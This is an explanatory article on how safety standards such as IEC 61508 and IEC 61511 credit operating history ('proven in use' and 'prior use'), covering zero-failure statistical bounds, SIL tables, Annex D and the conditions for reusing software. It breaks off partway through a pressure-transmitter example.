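# Operating history and proven-in-use arguments in safety certification

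## What it means to credit a system for its operating history

In safety certification, an assessor or regulator decides whether a system is fit for a role in which its failure could hurt people. Most of the evidence concerns how engineers made the system, including their written requirements, design reviews, tests and analyses of what could go wrong. Some safety standards also let a manufacturer offer the system's operating history, a documented record of how much it was used, under what conditions, and which failures were seen. Giving operating-history credit means accepting that record in place of some of the evidence the standard would otherwise require. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both call this kind of claim "proven in use".

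Suppose a manufacturer sells an industrial controller, a small computer that reads sensors and adjusts valves. Five hundred units have run day and night in ordinary factories for four years without a failure. A chemical company wants to use the same controller to keep the temperature of a reactor vessel within safe limits. IEC 61508 would normally require evidence that the developers followed prescribed methods at each stage, but the manufacturer has none because the developers did not write the software with a safety role in mind. The manufacturer asks the assessor to accept the four years of failure-free operation in place of that evidence.

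In the talk *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) described owners of old, very reliable equipment who cannot sell it to new customers without satisfying IEC 61508. They lack the necessary documents because the rules were looser when they built it. Ladkin also described a choice between two lifts in a mine shaft. The engineer for the first lift reports that its safety software has run for fifteen years without failing. The second lift's software had the same record but no paperwork, so the team rewrote all of it. The new software is perfectly documented but would be making its first trip.

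Most people would take the old lift, because a rewrite discards software that has worked and may introduce new mistakes. This is the basic argument for giving credit for operating history. The example slightly favours that argument, though, because the old software has already done the job the passenger needs for fifteen years, whereas the controller would be moving to a new job.

If the assessor agrees, the operating record replaces the missing development evidence and little else. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the standard's two options as route 1S, for an item developed to the standard, and route 2S, for one with a long operating record instead. Either way, the engineers who build the reactor's safety system around the controller still have to verify and validate the whole system.

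### Faults, failures and demands

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what it should. A fault is a defect that can cause a failure, but it can remain in a system for years without causing one.

IEC 61508 distinguishes two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time, as when a capacitor dries out. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. The distinction is imperfect. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, pointed out that a stray particle of light flipping a bit in memory is random but hardly counts as degradation.

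Software failures are systematic. All five hundred controllers leave the factory with the same software faults, which cause failures "when the input data activate them", according to an ISO technical report quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*. Much of the development evidence that the manufacturer lacks exists to keep such faults out, so an operating record offered in its place has to be good evidence about systematic failures. It is much harder to see how four years of operation could provide that than how it could provide evidence about capacitors.

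How to count failures depends on what the system does. A demand is one occasion on which a safety function has to act. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend the probability of failure on demand for a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For a system that actively controls a dangerous process, they recommend a rate of failures over time. A household fuse does both jobs, carrying current continuously and breaking the circuit on demand.

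IEC 61508 uses both measures to define its four safety integrity levels (SILs). Low-demand operation means an average of less than one demand a year, and high-demand operation means an average of one or more a year. In continuous operation, the safety function is part of normal running. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the bands as follows.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
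|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A function with a failure probability of 0.005 per demand fails about once in 200 demands and falls within SIL 2. A SIL applies to a particular safety function, not to a device as a whole. Higher SILs also bring stricter requirements for hardware architecture, software methods, tools and procedures. According to Lundteigen, these requirements accompany the failure probabilities because the probabilities leave out some types of failure and give engineers little guidance on how to build a system.

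Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, observe that IEC 61508 sets a reliability figure for the whole safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share. The standard recommends development methods for software instead. A manufacturer who argues from hours of use is therefore trying to establish a reliability figure for the software, which the usual route does not produce.

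### From a clean record to a bound

Let r be the controller's failure rate per hour, and assume that it is constant. Divide T hours of operation into n short slices. The chance of a failure in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through that slice is 1 − rT/n. If the slices are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

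exp(−rT).

That is the probability of a clean record. A system with a high failure rate could still produce one by luck, so the useful question is how high r could be before a clean record became implausible. Take "implausible" to mean a chance of 5%:

exp(−rT) = 0.05
rT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996
r ≈ 3/T.

Any failure rate above 3/T would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. An assessor who wants a stricter test can use 1% instead, which raises the bound to 4.6/T because −ln(0.01) is 4.605. These are the zero-failure rules for 95% and 99% confidence.

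The five hundred controllers have run for 500 × 4 × 8,760 hours, or 17.5 million hours. With no failures, the 95% bound is 3 divided by 17.5 million, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and the 99% bound is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Both are within the SIL 2 band for continuous operation, although IEC 61508's table requires more hours for a SIL 2 claim.

For a function that acts on demand, the same argument uses the number of demands instead of hours. If p is the probability of failure on each demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p. To support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand demands at 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs 2,995 demands without a failure. If the chemical company had wanted the controller for emergency shutdown, the 17.5 million hours would have been no evidence on their own. The assessor would have needed to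 know how many times a controller had been required to shut something down.

Statisticians call the demand-by-demand model a Bernoulli process and its continuous-time counterpart a Poisson process. In both, the chance of failure does not depend on past operation, so a controller that has run for a million hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. Its long record gives an observer evidence about how reliable the controller is, but does not make it more reliable.

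The probability on demand in this model also differs somewhat from the quantity in the SIL table. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the standard's average probability mainly measures how much of the time hardware is unavailable, given its tests and repairs, while the Bernoulli probability stays constant for the life of the product.

### Records that contain failures

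With f failures in T hours, the obvious estimate of the rate is f/T. This works well enough when f is ten or more, but it gives zero for a clean record, which nobody should believe. The bound extends more gracefully. Find the rate at which the chance of seeing f failures or fewer in T hours is 5%. The answer is

r = χ²/(2T),

where χ² is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution, a standard statistical curve available in any spreadsheet, with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom. For f = 0 that point is 5.991. Half of it is 2.996, and the zero-failure rule reappears.

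*Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (Chen, 2023) tabulates the number to divide by T to get the bound. At 95% confidence, that number is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 16.96 for ten. A single failure among the five hundred controllers would raise the bound from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still within SIL 2.

Some engineers find that far too forgiving. They argue that a systematic failure proves a fault exists, so the manufacturer must fix it and start counting again from zero. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, insist on the restart because software that ran for 10,000 hours without failing is not equivalent to software that failed ten times and was fixed ten times. The Analog Devices article questions the policy, partly because it is hard to tell from a field report whether a failure was systematic.

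Hours added across many units also need careful interpretation. Chen's example is a standard life test of 45 semiconductor parts for 1,000 hours each. With no failures in those 45,000 device-hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of at least 15,000 hours. But no part ran for longer than 1,000 hours. The 15,000-hour figure describes the failure rate in a large population during its normal working life, and the test would not reveal whether every part wore out at 5,000 hours.

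### What 95% confidence means

The confidence level describes the procedure rather than any one controller, whose true failure rate is either below the bound or not. Under Chen's definition, if the same experiment and calculation were repeated many times at a 90% confidence level, 90% of the resulting intervals would contain the true failure rate.

People regularly read more into 95% confidence than it means. Even Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target. That reading follows if the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and updates on the record by Bayes' rule. The calculation then gives exactly the same bound, but as a probability about this controller. The starting assumption is strong, though, and someone with reason to distrust the developers need not accept it.

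Under either interpretation, the 95% accounts only for chance. If the factories reported only half of the failures, or the reactor sends the controller readings it has never received before, the bound is wrong by an amount that no confidence level reflects.

### How deterministic software can have a failure probability

This reasoning can apply to software, even though a program does not wear out and may always give the same output for the same input. Whether the program is correct on a given input is fixed, but the next input comes from the outside world and is random. A fixed function of a random quantity is itself random, so the program's correctness on the next run is random too. Ladkin gave this argument as a proof a few lines long in a mailing-list thread, answering Jean-Louis Boulanger's objection, which many engineers share, that a deterministic program is simply right or wrong. *Statistical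 Assessment of SW* (Bishop, 2015) is a reply in that thread.

Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, illustrates this with an urn that holds one ball for each run of the program. Each ball has the run's input written on it and is white if the output was right or black if it was wrong. The balls never change color because the software is deterministic. Someone who draws a ball blindly still has a definite chance of getting a black one, equal to the proportion of black balls in the urn.

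If the controller gives a wrong output for only one combination of sensor readings, its probability of failure on demand depends on how often that combination occurs. The same code has a probability of 10⁻⁴ in a plant where it occurs once in 10,000 demands and 10⁻² in a plant where it occurs once in 100. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment. It depends on the operational profile, meaning the inputs and conditions the system meets and how often each occurs.

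Ladkin argues that the inputs to a locomotive's control system can be treated as random even though the locomotive runs on a fixed track, because ice, wind, load and the state of the rails make them practically impossible to predict. Bishop added a complication from hardware, which is that small measurement errors near a threshold can decide whether a protection system trips, and either response may be correct.

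Daniels and Tudor dispute a different step. They accept that each run succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of failure is usually the same from one run to the next. Their example is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter passes 65,535 and wraps round to zero. After 65,535 successful runs, an observer is very confident in the program, but the next run is certain to fail.

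The example is sound, but it falls outside Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood limit the method to software that behaves as if it had no memory between runs, such as a reactor protection system that returns to a defined starting state after each use. They admit that little, if any, safety software is literally free of memory, but they show that some programs that use memory can still qualify. People still dispute how much real software behaves this way, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

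### The assumptions behind the rule

Ladkin and Littlewood report, from colleagues who work as assessors, that many developers want to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL. In their judgement this generally fails because the conditions for the mathematics did not hold. These developers rely on Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508, and Ladkin complained in the 2016 talk that it had not changed since the 1997 edition. A revised Annex D is forthcoming. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists the vote on the new edition of part 7 as closing on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of the standard.

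The bounds of 3/T and 4.6/T hold only if all of the following are true.

- The failure rate, or the probability of failure on demand, is constant.
- Runs are independent, with nothing left over from one that could affect the next.
- The version in the new role is the version that built up the record.
- The new use presents the same inputs as the old, with the same frequencies.
- Somebody noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another failure masked.
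- The hours are hours of real operation, and exclude units that sat in a warehouse as spares.
- Nothing outside the record influenced the result. Ladkin and Littlewood tell of software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

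## Industrial safety systems: the hours IEC 61508 asks for

The controller's manufacturer is trying to establish what IEC 61508 calls systematic capability, a grade for how far engineers can rely on a component not to fail through a fault in its design or software. The grades run from SC 1 to SC 4, matching the SILs, so a SIL 2 safety function normally needs components of at least SC 2. Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, gives existing software three routes to a grade. Route 1S is development to the standard, route 2S is proven in use, and route 3S is for software whose developers followed some other process. Under route 3S, an assessor reviews the existing specifications, design documents and test results and decides whether they are good enough.

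The manufacturer could try route 3S, but someone would first have to write most of the missing documents. Only route 2S uses the four years of operation as evidence.

People often confuse route 2S with route 2H. A vendor's article, *How Operational History Can Justify Safety Integrity Level Capability* (2026), even uses "Route 2H" as the name for proven in use. The H stands for hardware, and the route concerns how much redundancy the hardware needs. Two shut-off valves in a row on one pipe have a hardware fault tolerance of one, because either valve can stop the flow if the other sticks. Route 1H determines the necessary fault tolerance partly from an analysis of how each component can fail, while route 2H relies on failure data from the field. A company with good records of how often its valves stick has evidence for route 2H, but those records don't show whether the software that commands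 both valves has a fault. Analog Devices more accurately lists route 2H among concepts similar to proven in use.

### The conditions in clause 7.4.10

For the details of route 2S, part 3 refers to clause 7.4.10 in part 2. The clause has four main conditions.

The component must have a restricted and clearly specified function, so that it is clear what the record covers. A sensor that only reports a temperature meets this condition far more easily than a general-purpose computer. Its maker must also have a documented history. In its summary of the equivalent clause in the first edition, the automation company Omron adds that the claimed failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis and adequate data collection. The past conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Where they differ, clause 7.4.10.3 requires an impact analysis, a study of whether each difference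 could matter.

The standard does not list the differences to look for. Analog Devices suggests the temperature range, the clock speed, how fast the power supply starts up and the spread of the input values. Under the first edition, a supplier whose conditions differed had to show by analysis and testing that hidden systematic faults were unlikely enough for the required SIL. The assessor also had to consider how complex and novel the component was, how much the plant relied on it and what would happen if it failed.

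The *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) of the 61508 Association, a British industry group, warns that the approach looks attractive but is very demanding. Under the policy, the user needs at least a formal system for gathering reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. The user also needs records of hours in use and firmware revisions, evidence about the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, and proof that somebody reviews the data regularly. The maker of the five hundred controllers would have to get much of this from its customers, who had no reason to collect it when the controllers were doing ordinary factory work.

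### A hardware clause applied to software

The 2010 edition allows route 2S for both hardware and software, but the clause was a poor fit for software from the start. Part 2 covers complete systems including their hardware and explicitly excludes software. An engineer comparing two uses of a valve can list what might affect it, such as pressure, temperature and corrosive gases. Software depends on the values it receives, their order and timing, and whatever else the processor is doing, so it is much harder to judge whether two uses are "sufficiently similar".

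Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, illustrates the danger with an invented temperature sensor. Version 1.4 of its software has run for about half a million hours on 100 units without a dangerous failure. A chip maker then discontinues some of the sensor's secondary chips, and the supplier switches to replacements after checking very carefully that they execute the same instructions exactly as before. A new customer installs the sensor in a plant that reaches 500°C for a few hours every day. The earlier plants got that hot only when something had gone wrong, and their operators then shut them down, which also restarted the software.

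In the heat, the new chips report errors more often than the old ones did, sometimes four at once. The software reserves too little memory for logging them, so the third time four errors arrive together, the log overflows and the software stops. The sensor now fails dangerously about once every two weeks, whereas SIL 1 allows roughly one dangerous failure in ten years.

The new plant was within the sensor's specification, and the assessor in the story judged the two uses sufficiently similar, as the 2010 text permits. A very good impact analysis might have caught the problem, but the analyst would have had to consider four simultaneous errors and a log that nobody had ever seen fill up.

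### The table in Annex D

Annex D of part 7 gives how much failure-free operation each SIL requires. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reprints the annex from the first edition of 2000, and the 2010 edition kept the same figures.

| SIL | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
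|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

The demand columns apply to low-demand functions and the hour columns to high-demand or continuous ones. With 17.5 million hours, the five hundred controllers qualify for SIL 1 at either confidence level but not for SIL 2. They add 4.38 million hours a year, so they would need almost three more years without a failure to reach 30 million. Reaching SIL 3 would take 68 years in total. If the controllers performed emergency shutdowns instead, each would face less than one demand a year, and the group would need more than six years to meet 3,000 demands.

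Yet the zero-failure rule gives a 95% bound for those hours that is inside the SIL 2 band. Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires only 3 million hours to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁶, the limit for SIL 2. Their figures are a tenth of Annex D's at every level.

Both tables use the same formula, hours = 3/r at 95% confidence, and differ only in the failure rate r. The SIL 2 band runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood use the upper edge, because any rate below it is good enough for SIL 2. Annex D uses the lower edge, so a product that just meets its SIL 2 requirement has an upper bound on its failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary with SIL 3. The annex's worked example for SIL 3 also uses the lower edge, which gives 30,000 demands, so the choice is not a misprint.

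Annex D specifies 30 million hours for SIL 2, although 3 million would be enough to show that the failure rate is within the SIL 2 limit. The annex does not explain the extra factor of ten. Analog Devices offers a sensible reason, which is that a component is only one part of a safety function. If a sensor, a controller and a valve share an allowance of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the controller cannot use all of it, and a tenth is a reasonable share. Analog Devices also considers a designer who has calculated that the function needs a rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. That designer could argue for using the calculated figure, which would require about 5.7 million hours.

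Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires fewer hours than Annex D, and the difference can decide a case. They describe a client whose operating system has around 100 million failure-free hours, "way more than required" for SIL 3. That is more than three times what their table requires, but only a third of what Annex D requires. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, give the standard's minimum for SIL 1 as 300,000 hours, while Annex D gives 3 million.

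Schäbe and Braband report that EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience for SIL 3 and SIL 4, along with safety analysis and detailed records of changes. The standard does not explain the million-hour figure. By the zero-failure rule, a million hours without a failure support a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1, so most of the support for a SIL 3 or SIL 4 claim must come from the other evidence.

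Ladkin's sensor supplier also ends up with too few hours. The supplier corrects the software, releases it as version 1.5 and collects another half a million failure-free hours, this time in hot plants. By the upper-edge calculation, that is enough for SIL 1. A customer then needs a sensor for a SIL 2 function, which would require at least 3 million hours, and buys from a competitor with much sparser operating records. Nobody asked the competitor for operating hours, because its developers had followed the methods that the standard recommends for SIL 2.

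### Showing that everything has already happened

Annex D also contains a method meant to show that past use has already exercised everything the program can do, rather than to estimate a failure rate. In the annex's example, 4,000 different tests would cover a program completely, and several installations have run it 7.5 million times. As a precaution, only one run in a hundred is counted, which leaves 75,000.

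If each run exercises one of the 4,000 properties at random, the chance that 75,000 runs all miss a particular property is

(1 − 1/4,000)⁷⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2 × 10⁻⁹.

Multiplying by 4,000 gives about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ as the chance that the runs missed anything.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that every property is equally likely to come up. A working controller processes ordinary readings nearly all the time and may never encounter a broken sensor and a power dip in the same second. The calculation also depends on 4,000 being the right number, and manufacturers using route 2S tend to lack the design knowledge needed to confirm that.

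### How similar is similar enough?

Annex D provides "initial guidelines" and restricts its techniques to people competent in statistical analysis. It allows a supplier to combine experience from several sites if they have identical software versions, similar operational profiles and an effective system for reporting failures. Its formulas impose further conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood set stricter conditions in their paper, which they wrote to replace the annex.

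| | Annex D | Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Similar profile when combining sites; equal distribution for the formulas | Identical distribution |
| Independence | Runs independent as regards the cause of a failure | Independent runs, from software shown to be deterministic and effectively stateless |
| Starting state | No condition | The same defined state for every run, or exceptions recognised and left out of the count |
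| Chance of failure | Constant over time for continuous operation | Shown to be constant in all cases |
| Failure detection | An "adequate mechanism" | Perfect detection, including masked failures, with no false alarms |

Ladkin and Littlewood insist on identical inputs because a small difference can cause failures that do not appear in the operating history. For example, some safety software has a maintenance mode that lets a technician look at its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software does not perform its safety function during that time. The manufacturer leaves those periods out of the operating history because they are not part of normal use. If a new plant occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

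How closely the new plant's inputs must match those in the operating history depends on the failure probability being claimed. If a combination of inputs that makes the software fail accounts for one demand in a thousand at the new plant, it adds 10⁻³ to the probability of failure on demand. A supplier who wants to claim 10⁻⁴ therefore has to account for inputs that occur once in ten thousand demands, and almost nobody knows a plant that well before it starts running. Taken literally, the requirement for a match would rule out most proven-in-use claims for software. Ladkin and Littlewood seem to accept this, and say that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough.

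### Software with memory

A program is stateless if its output depends only on its current input, which is rarely true of safety software. To show how the Bernoulli model can still apply to a program that uses memory, Ladkin and Littlewood take a function that acts when a temperature rises too fast. The software has to store earlier readings, because a single reading of 80°C cannot show the rate of rise. They divide the function into two parts. One stores the readings with their times, calculates the rate of rise and sends a signal if the rate passes a threshold. The other carries out the protective action when it receives the signal. This second part needs no memory, because its response depends only on the signal, and they conclude that the model can apply to the function as a whole.

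They extend the idea to any program that regularly resets itself to a known state. Everything the program receives between two resets counts as one long input. If the program reads 80°C, 82°C and 90°C and then resets, its input for that run is the sequence of all three readings.

The method requires that the part that prepares the data be correct, or that somebody recognise its failures and deal with them separately. If the first part of the temperature function miscalculates the rate of rise, it may never send the signal to the protective part, whose record then shows no failure even though the vessel overheats.

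The approach also gets weaker as the time between resets gets longer. A sequence of three readings may well occur again, but an operating system that runs for months without a restart receives a single input months long, which no future run will repeat.

Schäbe, who worked at the testing company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, who worked at Siemens, think the statelessness condition is unnecessary. In their model, the software's output can depend on every input since it started. Each fault produces its own stream of failures, and the gaps between failures can follow almost any pattern. They then apply Grigelionis's theorem that the sum of many independent streams of rare events behaves like a Poisson process. If the theorem applies, the usual formula for hours also works for software with memory.

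Schäbe and Braband still require the outside world to trigger faults at random, in a pattern that does not change over time. The old and new environments must be similar, every failure must be observable and recorded, and the records must show when each unit was out of service. They also say that a bug fix usually creates a different component, whose operating hours are counted from zero. Their disagreement with Ladkin and Littlewood is therefore about memory and whether the environments must be identical or only similar. They want standards committees to set minimal requirements and assessors to make sure that suppliers meet them.

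The theorem is most convincing for a large program with many obscure faults and much less so for a small program with one fault left. It does not cover Daniels and Tudor's overflowing counter, because nothing random triggers that failure. A clean record doesn't help an assessor tell these programs apart, because it contains no failures to examine for a pattern.

### The 2016 specification for reused software

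In 2016 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, addressed the borrowed hardware clause in a ten-page technical specification, TS 61508-3-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. It applies to software that a developer wants to reuse in a SIL 1 or SIL 2 safety function.

- A description of the software and its previous use must exist, and it must meet the standard's rules for a software requirements specification.
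- The supplier must document every combination of input data, order of execution and timing that will occur in the new use.
- Those combinations must have occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency.
- The hardware must be identical, including the processor, memory, clock and bus behaviour, and so must the pattern of demands.
- The supplier must test the software together with the hardware it will run on, and estimate how much confidence each test provides.

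This is much closer to Ladkin and Littlewood than to the 2010 text. The rule on identical hardware would have invalidated the claim for Ladkin's sensor as soon as its chips changed.

According to the specification, analogue inputs or a clock signal can make a claim difficult. The reactor controller has both problems, since temperature varies continuously and the controller has to react in time. IEC suggests dividing the inputs into groups mathematically, so that the supplier can document groups rather than individual values. For instance, all readings between 80°C and 90°C might form one group. That would help, but somebody must then show from the design that the software treats every reading in a group alike.

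The restriction to SIL 1 and SIL 2 fits the advice elsewhere in the standard. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces an informal scale with three levels of rigour. Field trials are an example of the lowest level, which is the suggested minimum for SIL 1 and SIL 2. For SIL 3, the advice is to use methods with objective acceptance criteria where available. The guide recommends arguments from confidence in use at SIL 3 wherever possible, but in addition to its other checks.

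The IEC issues a technical specification when it cannot get enough support for a full standard or when the subject is still developing. The IEC intended this specification to replace the wording of route 2S at the next revision, so the looser reference to part 2 has stayed in the standard.

### The third edition

That revision is now almost complete. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the new part 3 includes the 2016 requirements in its main text and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4, the two highest grades. Under the existing Annex D, those grades need between 300 million and 4.6 billion hours of operation, depending on the grade and the confidence level. IEC's summary of the changes does not specify what additional evidence a supplier will need. IEC has also reworded Annex D in part 7 and given it new explanations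 and examples. In 2015, Schäbe and Braband had already described the annex as controversial and under revision.

As of early December 2026, IEC has finished voting on parts 3 and 7 of IEC 61508 but has not published them, and its catalogue still lists both as "in development". IEC held the vote on its draft of part 3 (2025) from 21 February to 16 May 2025. It registered the final text on 1 June 2026 and closed the final vote on 13 November.

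Some other published dates are outdated or easy to misread. One catalogue lists 14 September 2026 as the publication date of part 3, directly below the words "Not Published". A page on the 61508 Association's website still gives early 2026 as the expected date of the draft for vote, which IEC had circulated about a year before then. The page's forecast that the new edition will be published in early 2027 remains plausible. Until it is published, the 2010 edition is current, and the figure for claiming SIL 2 from continuous operation is still 30 million hours.

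## Process plants: justifying a device by prior use

Route 2S depends on what a manufacturer can show about its own product. The chemical company that owns the reactor can instead justify a device from experience of using it. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, allows this for companies that run chemical plants, refineries or paper mills, and calls it "prior use".

The device is part of a safety instrumented system, which brings a process to a safe state when something goes dangerously wrong. Sensors measure the process, a logic solver (usually a specialised computer) decides whether to act, and final elements, mostly valves, carry out the action. The standard's guidance, IEC 61511-2, gives the example of closing a valve within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. A pressure transmitter on the vessel supplies the reading. Plants use similar transmitters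 for everyday control, so a company may already know a model well when someone proposes it for a safety function.

### Two ways to select a device

Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1, a device for a SIL 1, SIL 2 or SIL 3 function must either comply with IEC 61508 or satisfy the clauses on prior use. A device for a SIL 4 function must comply with IEC 61508. Plant operators usually meet this requirement by buying a device that an outside assessor has certified.

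Either way, the user has to show that the device is reliable enough, that the system has enough redundancy and that systematic faults are unlikely enough. Prior use can satisfy only the last requirement, so a user who relies on it still has to obtain a random failure rate separately.

Clause 11.5.3 requires evidence about four things:

- the manufacturer's systems for managing quality and controlling changes to its products
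- the identity and specification of the device
- its performance in similar operating profiles and physical environments
- the volume of operating experience.

The clause requires more detailed evidence for a more complex device or a higher SIL, but it does not set a number of operating hours. Its notes suggest that a plant keep a list of approved sensors and valves, add a device only after enough operating experience, remove any that perform badly, and record the process in which each one works.

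Experience outside safety systems also counts, because a sensor or valve usually does the same job there as in a safety system. This argument is more convincing for sensors than for valves. A pressure transmitter measures all day in either role, but a control valve moves constantly, while a shutdown valve may stand open for a year before it has to close.

In its recommendation NE 130, NAMUR, an association of process companies that use automation equipment, specifies how much operating experience a device needs. Bennerscheid and Kleinert (2025), in *Alternative Ansätze zur Betriebsbewährtheit*, give the current figures as 10,000 hours in ten different applications for general approval, or 100,000 hours in one application for approval limited to that application. The earlier rule was ten devices for a year. Netter (2011), in *How Safety Found its Feet*, reports that a 1994 German standard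 used the same figure to show that a system was sufficiently free of design faults.

By the zero-failure rule, 100,000 hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a limit too high even for SIL 1 in continuous operation. NAMUR's trial can expose design faults that appear early in real service, but it provides very little evidence about rare ones. NE 130 therefore adds other checks, including a search for manufacturers' recalls and for faults reported at other plants.

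### Stricter rules for programmable devices

The requirements also depend on how freely the user can program the device. A modern pressure transmitter contains software, but the user can change only settings such as the measuring range, so the standard treats it as a fixed-program device. Engineers program most logic solvers in a restricted language designed for plant control. A computer programmed in a general-purpose language gives the user the most freedom and is the hardest to judge from past use.

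| Device | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program, such as a transmitter | Prior use allowed | Prior use allowed | Prior use allowed, with a formal assessment and a safety manual |
| Logic solver with a restricted language | Prior use allowed | Prior use allowed, with a formal assessment and a safety manual | IEC 61508 only |
| Logic solver with a general-purpose language | IEC 61508 only | IEC 61508 only | IEC 61508 only |

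For any programmable device, the user must identify the features the plant will not use and show that they are unlikely to interfere with the safety function. The evidence must also cover the input and output signals, the modes of use and the particular configuration. According to the guidance, experience with a controller running simple logic may not be relevant if the new job involves complex calculations.

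A logic solver for SIL 2 also needs protection against changes to its code, checks that its program steps run in the right order, and tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults. It must not use artificial intelligence or reconfigure itself while running.

Prior use could also reduce the number of devices needed. The 2003 edition normally required two transmitters for a SIL 2 function, so that it would survive one failure, and three for SIL 3, so that it would survive two. A prior-use case reduced each number by one if users could adjust only the device's process settings and had protected those settings against changes. NE 130 followed the same pattern in 2010, with a single device for SIL 2 and a redundant pair for SIL 3, according to Process Engineering's *Namur highlights 'proven-in-use' safety issue* (2010).

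### What changed in 2016

The second edition of IEC 61511 still allows prior use but controls versions more tightly. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, quotes a new clause that requires every device selected by prior use to have a specified revision number and come under a procedure for managing changes. If the device changes, somebody must evaluate the change and justify the continued use of the old evidence. This is less strict than the rule that any new version starts with no operating history.

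The new edition also requires a safety manual for the system at every SIL, aligns the redundancy rules with route 2H, and makes companies reassess their safety systems periodically during operation. They must collect data on how often each system has to act and how reliably it does. IEC TR 61511-4, an explanatory report from 2020, says that designers commonly used overly optimistic data that did not apply to the plant's operating environment.

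In a smaller change, the 2016 text lets a user combine IEC 61508 compliance with prior use as evidence. It joins the two with "and/or", as quoted in BIC Magazine's *Selecting instrumentation and controls for safety applications* (2017), whereas the 2003 text used "or else".

### Who makes the claim

The company that runs the plant is responsible for a prior-use claim. IEC 61511 does not cover manufacturers' claims that their devices are suitable for safety systems, which fall under IEC 61508 instead. The company may delegate the assessment to a supplier, but the 61508 Association stresses that the company keeps overall responsibility. NAMUR warned operators in 2010 that when they bought a "proven-in-use" device, they still had to check that it suited their process.

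German rules go further and, according to Bennerscheid and Kleinert, require a plant to show operating experience for every field device (a sensor or valve) in a safety system, even if the manufacturer developed the device to IEC 61508.

A manufacturer and a user have different evidence. The manufacturer may have thousands of units in service but know little about the conditions they work in or what happens to them later. ABB, for example, calculated failure rates for the sensor part of its pressure transmitters using only operating hours from the warranty period, when customers have most reason to return a failed unit. The user knows the fluid, the temperature and the maintenance history, but may have only a few dozen units.

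### A pressure transmitter

Suppose the chemical company has used twenty transmitters of one model in everyday control for five years and now wants to use one for the 100-bar trip. For each unit, the company needs the serial number, location, hardware and firmware versions, installation date, process fluid, and range of temperature and pressure. It also needs a record of every repair, test and failure, with a judgement about whether each failure would have been dangerous in the new role.

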